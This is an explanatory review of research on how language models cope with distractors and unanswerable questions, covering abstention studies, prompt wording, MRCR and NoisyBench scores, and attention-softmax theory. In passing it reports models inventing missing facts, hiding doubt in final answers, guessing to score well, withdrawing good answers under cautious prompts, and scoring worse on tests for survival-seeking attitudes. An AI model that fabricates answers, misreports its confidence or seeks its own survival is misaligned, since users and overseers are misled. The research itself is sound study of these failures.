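The arithmetic and the survey of benchmarks are solid, but Kalai and colleagues have not shown that these benchmarks cause models to guess. Showing this would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. The incentive to guess also can't explain by itself why Claude and GPT models differ, since both face much the same benchmarks. One conjecture is that Anthropic and OpenAI weight those benchmarks differently in training or reward abstention differently.

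Kalai and colleagues also argue that the first stage of training produces false statements even if the training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. This argument explains errors in recalling facts better than it explains why a model picks the wrong one of two clauses in its prompt.

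### Training that reduces abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that some kinds of training make models abstain less. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. One gives the dose of a drug as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but does not say how much the dog weighs. The benchmark does not plant distractors or vary the length of the text, so it measures only the general tendency to abstain.

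Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem.

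Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one set of mathematics problems it became worse at abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a version after each stage of training, so abstention can be compared across stages. The first stage used example answers, and the second used data on which of several answers was preferred. These two stages mostly increased abstention, but not on questions with missing information. Abstention fell after the last stage, which used a program to check answers and rewarded correct ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear reward for correct answers teaches a model little about questions that have no correct answer.

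The reasoning models' written reasoning also contained more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. Some wrong answers may therefore occur because the model leaves the doubt in its reasoning out of its final answer.

Joren and colleagues found that even a little training can stop a model from abstaining. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in three ways on 2,000 examples and tested it with retrieved passages. The table gives the results on Musique.

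| Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| Every example has an answer | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 |
| "I don't know" in a random 20% | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 |
| "I don't know" in 20%, all with insufficient context | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 |

When every training example had an answer, the model stopped abstaining altogether. Adding 400 "I don't know" examples barely restored abstention, which surprised the researchers. They warn that training was unstable and that versions saved at different points gave very different results. Still, the experiment shows that training only on examples with answers can eliminate abstention, at least in a small model.

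### Instructions not to make things up

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and tested four commercial models on inputs up to each model's length limit. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference, and others had no answer in the text.

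The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The stricter prompt added an instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table gives averages over all lengths and positions. The last two columns show how often the model avoided inventing an answer.

| Model | Planted facts found, standard (%) | Planted facts found, stricter (%) | Nothing invented, standard (%) | Nothing invented, stricter (%) |
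|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 | 90.3 | 74.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 91.2 |

The stricter prompt had a large effect on GPT-5 mini and almost none on Gemini or Claude. GPT-5 mini invented answers more often than any other model with the standard prompt, but less often than Claude or Gemini with the stricter one. A few lines of instruction can therefore change how model families rank on caution.

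The instruction caused the largest drop in planted facts found at 272,000 tokens, the longest text GPT-5 mini could accept. At that length, the share found fell from 89% to 72%, while the share of questions for which the model invented nothing rose from 73% to 90%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the drop to refusals. If they are right, and if answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, the instruction is worth using only when an invented answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

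Another test spread ten facts through the text in nine different patterns. GPT-5 mini found none of the ten when it had the stricter prompt and the facts were clustered in the middle. The paper treats these ten failures as strong statistical evidence, but each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, and the model answered all the quiz's questions in a single output, so one refusal could have caused all ten failures.

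The novels contained no planted rival answers, so the experiment measures caution in long texts but not resistance to distractors.

A prompt that makes a model more cautious can make it withhold good answers as well as bad ones. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with an example of an unanswerable question added to the prompt. The models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously attempted. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered. About three quarters of the withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5, so the extra caution mostly removed good answers.

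Offering a model a specific way to abstain can also, by itself, make it abstain much more often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models, using factual questions without documents. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than a percentage point, which shows that the models were responding to the offered reply rather than the stakes.

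Moon reports that in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four larger, leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered the abstention rate of Google's open model Gemma by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. When a user insisted on a claim, the abstention rate of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, rose by 41.3 points. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, which may explain part of the rise, because the study counted a reply that it could not do so as an abstention.

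### Whether the families still differ

The clearest sign that Claude and GPT models still fail differently comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis that asks models to answer from memory and has no distractors. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all 2026 models. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers rather than abstentions, so it doesn't show which model gave the most wrong answers.

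Claude models also make up facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude gave the name of an investment fund.

Models also differ in how often they choose a wrong option when the correct one is missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested this by removing the correct answers from multiple-choice benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of wrong choices on every benchmark, ranging from 17% on QuALITY, a set of reading questions, to 54% on a set of medical questions with images. The Qwen models chose a wrong option on 90% to 100% of the questions.

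The remaining options in such a test compete with one another, as distractors do, but the model sees them in a short list and doesn't have to find them in a long text. In one comparison, the way the test offered abstention also changed the error rate for all eleven models, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary questions.

Models from the same company can also differ. In a stricter version of the test, a model had to match every available answer to its question and decline every question whose answer was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this for 30.0% of the groups of questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash for 23.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite for 6.3%.

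A fair comparison of model families needs to measure unnecessary abstentions and wrong answers on the same questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this for eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models, using multiple-choice questions. Each question appears once with the correct option and once with that option replaced by another distractor, and both versions include an option to abstain. A model therefore can't do well on both versions by always abstaining or always picking an answer.

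The same design would work for long documents. An experimenter could ask for the notice period in a supply file that contains the superseded draft, once with the signed agreement and once without it. None of these 2026 tests includes a competing answer in a long text, so we don't know whether the newest Claude and GPT models still differ in the way Chroma found in 2025.

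## Benchmark results for reasoning models and current models

Most controlled experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. For later models, the main evidence is the standard test scores that developers publish when they release a model. One of these tests, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), requires a model to tell similar passages apart.

### How MRCR works

Google introduced MRCR in 2024, and OpenAI later released its own version with public data. Mai and Attia describe OpenAI's version in *HELM Long Context*. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking an assistant for pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs. Several of the requests are identical. At the end, the user asks the model to reproduce a particular reply, such as the second poem about tapirs. The other tapir poems are distractors, which a careful reader can rule out by counting.

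Suppose the user asks three times for the title of a poem about tapirs, with long stretches of other conversation in between, and gets these replies:

1. Tapir at Dawn
2. Tapir at Dusk
3. Tapir in Rain

The user then asks for the second title, with the code "X7" in front of it. A response without the code scores 0. If the code is there, a program compares the rest of the response with the correct text:

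score = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

The correct title, "X7 Tapir at Dusk", scores 1. The wrong title "X7 Tapir at Dawn" scores 20/26, or 0.77, because its first 10 characters match and each title has 13, not counting spaces. A model that replies "I can't find a second title" scores 0.

Real replies are much longer and probably have less text in common, so copying the wrong one should score far below 0.77. It can still earn partial credit, while abstaining earns nothing. An MRCR score of 76% is therefore an average similarity, and the share of questions the model got right may be lower.

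Developers call each copy a needle. The 8-needle version has eight identical requests, so one reply is correct and seven are distractors.

### Scores with eight copies

The table gives developers' own results on the 8-needle version of MRCR v2. The GPT figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 figures are from allthings.how, which summarizes an Anthropic system card. The figures for the other two models are from Buntz (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*.

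| Model | Shorter input (tokens) | Score (%) | Longest input (tokens) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100.0 | 512,000–1 million | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256,000–512,000 | 91.5 | 512,000–1 million | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 256,000 | 59.2 | 1 million | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 256,000 | 91.9 | 1 million | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128,000 | 77 | 1 million | 26.3 |
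| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 1 million | 18.5 |

As in Chroma's experiment, the same number of distractors hurt performance more in longer texts. Every model with scores at two input lengths did worse at the longer one.

The lowest scores are close to chance. A model picking at random among the eight replies would be right 12.5% of the time. If wrong replies earned an average of 7% in partial credit, it would score about 18.6%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra almost always picks the right reply, even in the longest inputs.

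Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than the model it replaced, even though its score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A newer model that is better at other work can therefore be worse at telling copies apart. The lower score doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 returned the wrong copies or declined to answer. It may have declined, since an earlier test of factual knowledge found it fairly ready to abstain.

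The rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI reports the best score a model reached at any level of reasoning effort, and its longest category includes inputs as short as half a million tokens. Settings can also change a single model's score. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens in the later system card, but 76% in the figures Buntz reported at its launch. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, but the large gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.7 probably reflects a real difference.

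Google has its own version of the test, GDM-MRCR v2, and has run it on rival models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives these scores for eight copies, averaged up to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5 |

These four models' scores come from the same test, which makes the comparison better than one based on several announcements. However, Google chose the test and the settings, and its new model scored highest.

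Scores with fewer copies are harder to compare. GPT-5 scores 95.2% with two copies at 128,000 tokens on LLM Stats' leaderboard *OpenAI-MRCR*. Guessing between two copies would give at least 50%, so this test is much easier than the eight-copy test.

Public leaderboards do not necessarily check scores independently. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* ranks eight models, but the developers reported all eight scores themselves, and the site marks none as verified. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first with 93.0%, and GPT-6 Astra is not listed.

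The Claude and Gemini models in these tables are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra among that month's releases.

A model with a perfect MRCR score could still answer "thirty days" when given the supply file. To return the third of eight poems, a model has to find them all and count, just as it would to return the third of eight amendments with the same heading. But the eight poems have equal standing and none contains a false claim, so MRCR doesn't test whether a model can tell which document to trust.

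### Two earlier benchmarks

NoLiMa (2025) makes the gold passage harder to recognize by wording it differently from the question. According to Chroma, models' scores on it drop significantly as the text grows. But 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, so a model may fail because it doesn't know, for example, that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki.

Chroma separately tested how a needle's wording affects accuracy by comparing all eight needles it had written for each question. In short texts, the better models did well even with the needles least similar to the question, so the models could understand those needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster with the less similar needles.

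A distractor may match the wording of a question more closely than the real answer does. Suppose someone asks about the "notice period" in a contract, and the signed clause says that the supplier "shall inform the buyer ninety days before withdrawal". A draft that uses the words "notice period" will look like the better match.

Stanford's HELM Long Context, from September 2025, is more independent than the developers' reports because the researchers ran every model themselves. They tested ten models, including Amazon's Nova models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4, on five tasks. One was OpenAI's MRCR. In two others, taken from RULER, models answered questions about short passages, padded to the chosen length with other passages from the same dataset. The last two were summarizing English novels and answering multiple-choice questions about them, with the main characters renamed so that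 models could not rely on having been trained on the book.

RULER samples its added passages from the dataset without selecting for resemblance to the question, so many are probably weak distractors, like the random passages that Gao and colleagues used. Each task also has only 100 examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when answers are marked right or wrong.

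Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128,000 tokens but counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, which amounts to counting words. At the usual rate of about 750,000 words per million tokens, 128,000 words are about 170,000 tokens. Of two tests labeled "128K", one can therefore be about a third longer than the other.

### *Lost in the Noise*

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distracting text to eleven existing tests:

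- Questions over retrieved documents: SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).
- Alignment: two sets of questions written by a model to detect worrying attitudes, such as a wish to survive, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.
- Tool use: TauBench's retail and airline tasks, in which a model handles customers' requests.

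Each model took the tests with no added text, with random documents, with random chat history from real chatbot users, and with hard negatives, which are texts that look relevant but don't help. The document tests already included hard negatives. For the other tests, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them, then used a model to discard any that changed the correct answer or gave it away. This left 2,766 examples in each condition.

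The table gives the simple average of each model's eleven scores. The last column is the percentage loss with hard negatives as the paper calculates it.

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Points lost with hard negatives | Loss in the paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 23.2 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 19.1 | 35.4 |
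| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 18.7 | 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 15.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 80.6 |

Hard negatives lowered every model's score the most. Even the random documents and chats, which are filler, lowered every average by 6 to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without added text but lost the most points with hard negatives, so a high score without distractors does not guarantee robustness to them.

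The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 80% in state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to the smallest DeepSeek model, and it depends heavily on the method of averaging. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for *n* scores is

harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ)

One score near zero makes the denominator very large and pulls the average down. On TauBench's retail tasks, this model scored 10.2% without distractors and 0.8% with hard negatives. Leaving out that test reduces the loss from 80.6% to about 51%. The simple average over all eleven tests falls by 45% with hard negatives. These losses are still severe, but the model is small and did poorly on several tests even without distractors.

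The losses also varied widely between tests. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG and from 70.2% to 35.2% on the logic questions. It lost only 4.5 points on competition mathematics and 1.6 on SealQA.

On MultihopRAG, five of the seven models fell to between 26% and 33%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 63.3%. Those two were also the only models run through the company Together AI, while the others ran on Google's service or the researchers' own machines. This may be a coincidence, but the difference in setup could have produced part of the gap.

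The reasoning results complicate the finding by Ghaffari and colleagues that records did harm only when they stated the same kind of fact as the answer. Many of the hard negatives for reasoning tests are background documents that state no rival answer, yet they halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the logic questions. One explanation is that a model may use whatever looks relevant when solving a problem, but can ignore anything that doesn't state the answer when looking up a single fact. Chroma describes a similar pattern in Latent List, a test in which a model tracks changes to a list in a computer program. Extra operations that cancelled each other out lowered scores more than extra print commands, which don't change the list.

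Lee and colleagues also claim that random text with no harmful intent can make models misaligned. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% on the bias test, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 93.0% to 33.7%, but their results table lists those scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%. The table's results on the survival questions support the claim better. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7% to 49.5%, and random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84.4% to 53.7%.

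A lower score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less aligned. Each BBQ question has three options, so choosing at random would score about 33%. DeepSeek's score with hard negatives was almost exactly that, so the distractors may only have made it worse at answering the questions.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models as agents with tools such as a search program and a calculator. The tools raised scores when there was no added text, but the agents did worse than the same models without tools when any of the three kinds of distractor was present. The researchers suggest that agents rely on what their tools return, and that a mistake in one step becomes an assumption in the next. They did not test these explanations separately.

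### Does reasoning before the answer help?

All seven models in *Lost in the Noise* reason before they answer, so reasoning doesn't make a model immune to distractors. But the main results don't include the same models with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether reasoning reduced or increased the damage.

Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor was to its question by comparing their vectors, the lists of numbers that search programs use to represent text. They then sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning came from the similarity rather than the amount of text.

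The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that more reasoning leads to worse performance when distractors are present. A confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, just as a hard exam question takes students longer and gets more wrong answers. The groups also probably mix the effect of similarity with the effect of distractor type, since hard negatives should be common in the most similar group and random documents in the least similar one. A direct test would give a model the same question and distractor several times and change only how long it may reason.

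In another test, the researchers added up to ten hard negatives to a question and measured the model's uncertainty over each token it wrote. Uncertainty rose steadily with the number of distractors. A model's uncertainty can therefore increase without showing in the text of its answer, and a system with access to the token probabilities could use them as a warning.

Chroma's LongMemEval comparison comes closer to a direct test because it switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Scores were higher with thinking modes on, though the gap between full and focused prompts remained. This is compatible with the pattern in *Lost in the Noise*, since reasoning can improve accuracy on average even if unusually long reasoning is a sign that the model is having difficulty. However, the chat histories were mostly unrelated text, so reasoning may help less when many passages closely resemble the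 answer.

MiniMax M1 comes in two versions, which can reason for up to 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. On the LLM Stats leaderboard for MRCR with two copies at 128,000 tokens, the first scores 76.1% and the second 73.4%. Doubling the allowance brought no gain, but this is weak evidence about the effect of more reasoning because the difference is small and the two versions also had different amounts of training.

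Developers' reports for newer models rarely allow even this comparison. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra did better on MRCR with more reasoning or with less. Some models can no longer be tested with reasoning switched off. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before answering, so experimenters can compare only different levels of effort.

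## Attention: theory and measurements inside models

Test scores show how often distractors make a model fail, but not what goes wrong inside it. Most explanations concern attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier text when it produces the next token. Gao et al. and Ghaffari et al. each derived a formula for how distractors interfere with attention. Researchers can check such formulas by running open models and reading their internal values.

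### How attention works

A model contains hundreds of *attention heads*, small units that work in parallel. Before the model produces a token, each head compares the latest token with every earlier one and gives each a score. (The score is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for each token, divided by the square root of the lists' length.) The head then converts the scores into shares with the *softmax* function:

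share of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The head's output is a mixture of information from all the tokens, weighted by each token's share of attention. The shares add up to 1, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it.

The exponentials magnify differences between scores. A token that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention, and one that scores 7 points higher gets about 1,100 times as much.

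Gao and colleagues give an example with 100 distractors in which the gold passage scores 9, a hard distractor scores 8 and an easy one scores 1. For simplicity, each passage counts as a single item. The exponentials of these scores are about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7. If all 100 distractors are easy, the gold passage's share of attention is 8,103 / (8,103 + 272), or 0.97. The table shows how this share changes as hard distractors replace easy ones.

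| Hard distractors out of 100 | Gold passage's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first ten hard distractors lower the share by 0.76, and the next ninety lower it by only 0.19 more. Each distractor adds the same amount to the denominator, so each has less effect as the denominator grows.

The number of hard distractors matters much more here than their proportion. When the number of easy distractors rises from 90 to 990, ten hard ones go from 10% of the total to 1%, but the gold passage's share only falls from 0.21 to 0.20. This agrees with the results showing that about 30 hard distractors lowered accuracy by similar amounts in short and long contexts.

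### The general formula

Gao and colleagues extend the example to any mixture of distractors. A distractor's *margin* is the gold passage's average score minus the distractor's. If Δₑ is the margin for easy distractors and Δₕ the margin for hard ones, an easy token adds e^(−Δₑ) times as much to the denominator as a gold token does, and a hard token adds e^(−Δₕ) times as much. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the gold passage's contribution gives

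gold passage's share = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

Here *p* is the proportion of distractors that are hard. The constant *a* is the number of distractor tokens times e^(−Δₑ), *b* is the same number times e^(−Δₕ), and *c* accounts for the question and instructions.

Strictly, *a*, *b* and *c* should each be divided by the number of tokens in the gold passage, which the paper leaves out. The omission changes the size of the share, but the curve is still convex, meaning that it falls most steeply at the start. To see why, write the denominator as

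*D* = 1 + *a* + *c* + *p*(*b* − *a*)

The slope of the curve is then −(*b* − *a*)/*D*². Hard distractors have the smaller margin, so *b* is larger than *a* and the slope is negative. As *p* rises, *D* grows and the slope flattens. When *b* is much larger than *a*, most of the fall happens at low values of *p*.

The formula gives every token in a passage the passage's average score. But a few tokens, such as "ninety days", may score far above the rest, and the exponentials would then give them most of the passage's attention. Shares calculated from averages are therefore approximate.

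### Margins in real models

*DySCO* (2026) describes *retrieval heads* as the attention heads, typically less than 5% of the total, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is producing. They help explain how a model copies text from far back in the context. Researchers can also find such heads by measuring how much attention each head gives to the relevant passage when the model processes a question.

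Gao and colleagues used a version of this method. For each setting, they used 50 examples to pick the best heads, about 1% to 2% of the total, and measured the margins on 150 other examples. They ranked the heads by raw scores because the shares became too small to compute reliably at 128,000 tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was about 7 to 10 points for easy distractors, which repeated the sentence about green grass, and about 2 to 3 points for hard ones. The average gap was 5.83 points, so a hard token drew about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. If 10% of distractors were hard, they would take about 97% of the attention given to distractors. Llama-3.2-1B had a slightly larger average gap of 6.52 points.

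In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the margins of hard and easy distractors shrank from 8.0 points when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 points when 90% were. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens the early drop, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over easy ones. But the reported ranges suggest that most of the change came from the easy distractors, whose margin varied by about 3 points, compared with about 1 point for the hard ones. How strongly a hard distractor competes with the gold passage depends on its own margin, so the shrinking gap adds little to the argument.

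The published margins also don't cover random Wikipedia passages. Measuring the margins for these passages would be a useful test of the theory, because on HotpotQA they lowered accuracy almost as much as hard distractors did.

### From attention to accuracy

Applying the formula to the measured margins gives a rough estimate of the gold passage's share in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The estimates below use margins of 8.5 and 2.5 points at both context lengths, with about 30 distractors in 4,000 tokens and about 1,000 in 128,000. They assume that the gold passage is as long as a distractor and ignore the question and instructions. The accuracy figures are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with the repeated sentence as filler.

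| Context (tokens) | Hard distractors | Estimated share of gold passage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.99 | 89.0 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 0.80 | 89.5 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.29 | 82.5 |
| 128,000 | 0% | 0.83 | 87.0 |
| 128,000 | 10% | 0.11 | 72.5 |
| 128,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 62.0 |

(The gold passage's length matters for these estimates. With the constants as the paper prints them, the share at 128,000 tokens with no hard distractors would be 0.04 instead of 0.83.)

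Accuracy is about the same at estimated shares of 0.80 and 0.99, and only 6.5 points lower at 0.29 than at 0.99. Larger losses appear only at much lower shares. This is consistent with accuracy not dropping early at 4,000 tokens, where the estimated share is still 0.80 after the first three hard distractors.

A low share of attention doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of the questions correctly when the estimated share was about 0.01. It may have learned some answers in training, or other heads may have attended to the gold passage. The estimate may also be too low if a few tokens in that passage scored far above its average.

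### Lowering the temperature

Softmax divides every score by a temperature (τ) before taking exponentials. A temperature below 1 widens the differences between scores, so it should help the model attend to the gold passage if that passage scores highest. Gao and colleagues lowered this temperature from 1 to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted the model because it had been trained at a temperature of 1.

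This was a weak test of the formula because the predicted benefit was small. In the worked example with ten hard distractors, a temperature of 0.9 raises the gold passage's share only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the change affected all heads, harm to heads with other functions could easily outweigh that gain.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also attributes the problem to softmax, which spreads attention more thinly as the number of documents grows. It studies versions of softmax that adjust to the number of documents. Another design scores whole documents partway through the model's layers and keeps only a shortlist, so the rejected documents receive no attention in later layers.

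### A limit set by the strongest distractor

The formula above adds up the contributions of all the distractors, while Ghaffari and colleagues consider only the one with the highest score. That highest score tends to rise as distractors are added, because each one is another chance of an unusually high score. Similarly, the tallest person in a large crowd is usually taller than the tallest in a small one.

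Their theorem assumes that the gold passage's score is never more than γ. The distractors' scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model also needs to give the gold passage at least a share ρ of its attention. Below that share, its accuracy is at most *a*₀, which could be the accuracy it gets from guessing or from memory. Then

accuracy ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) × Φ(*b*/σ)^*N*

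- *N* is the number of *effective distractors*, those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the gold passage. It can be much smaller than the number of tokens or passages.
- *b* is the score at which a single distractor can hold the gold passage's share down to ρ. It equals γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ) and is unrelated to the *b* in the earlier formula.
- Φ(*b*/σ) is the probability that one distractor scores below *b*.

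The proof has three steps:

1. If any distractor scores *b* or more, the gold passage's share is at most ρ, even if there are no other distractors. For example, if ρ is one half, a distractor that scores as high as the gold passage takes at least as much attention.
2. The gold passage can therefore get more than ρ only if all *N* distractors score below *b*. Because the scores are independent, the probability of this is Φ(*b*/σ) multiplied by itself *N* times.
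3. When that happens, accuracy is at most 1. Otherwise it is at most *a*₀. Averaging these limits according to their probabilities gives the formula.

If γ is 3, σ and τ are 1, ρ is one half and *a*₀ is 0, the theorem limits accuracy to 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. Keeping the limit at 87% would require a γ of about 3.6 with 1,000 distractors and 4.2 with 10,000. In general, to keep the limit from falling, the gold passage's margin over the average distractor has to grow roughly as σ√(2 log *N*), which increases slowly but without bound.

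The true requirement is stricter, because all the distractors take some attention. In the example with 100 distractors, they add about 165 to the softmax denominator on average, while the gold passage adds at most 20, so its share is only about 0.11. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gold passage would almost never get the share of one half that the model needs, yet the formula allows an accuracy of 87%. Once every distractor counts, the margin has to grow in proportion to log *N* rather than the square root of log *N*. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that a growing denominator can also cause failure, but their limit doesn't include this effect.

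### Tests of the theorem

The theory is hard to refute because nobody knows how many effective distractors a real text contains, and Ghaffari and colleagues did not measure the number directly. If 300 unrelated records do no harm, a defender of the theory can say that almost none of them were effective.

The researchers did test the assumption about scores, using Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They placed a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 unrelated sentences and ran ten trials at each size. For every head, they recorded the final token's attention to each sentence and used the logarithm of that value as a stand-in for the raw score.

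The results did not follow a bell curve, and statistical tests on Gemma rejected one at all three sizes. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common, rose in Gemma from 2.7 with 20 sentences to 9.1 with 100, but fell in Llama from 2.3 to 0.9. With 100 sentences, the values weren't independent in either model. A sentence's position alone also affected how much attention it received, whereas the theorem treats all distractors alike.

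Ghaffari and colleagues still consider √(2 log *N*) a useful guide to the highest distractor score. In Llama, the highest score averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 standardized units with 20, 50 and 100 sentences, close to the predicted 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. Gemma matched the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences, but not with 50 (4.18 against 2.80).

But √(2 log *N*) is accurate only when *N* is extremely large. If values follow a bell curve, the highest of 20, 50 or 100 averages about 1.87, 2.25 or 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Llama's highest values were therefore roughly 20% above what the assumption implies, so the close match with the prediction is partly a coincidence.

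Gemma also found the code in all 30 trials, so the filler caused no mistakes. The test doesn't show how scores behave among decoys that do cause mistakes.

The theorem's curve fits GPT-4o's accuracy only loosely, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect fit), even though it has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match. The curve declines gradually from 93% to 78%, without the sudden drop and plateau in GPT-4o's results. The fitted value of *a*₀ is 0.78, so if the theorem described the cause correctly, GPT-4o would have to answer 78% of the questions correctly even when it gave the true statement too little attention. That is far more than a model could get by guessing among the true value and several decoys.

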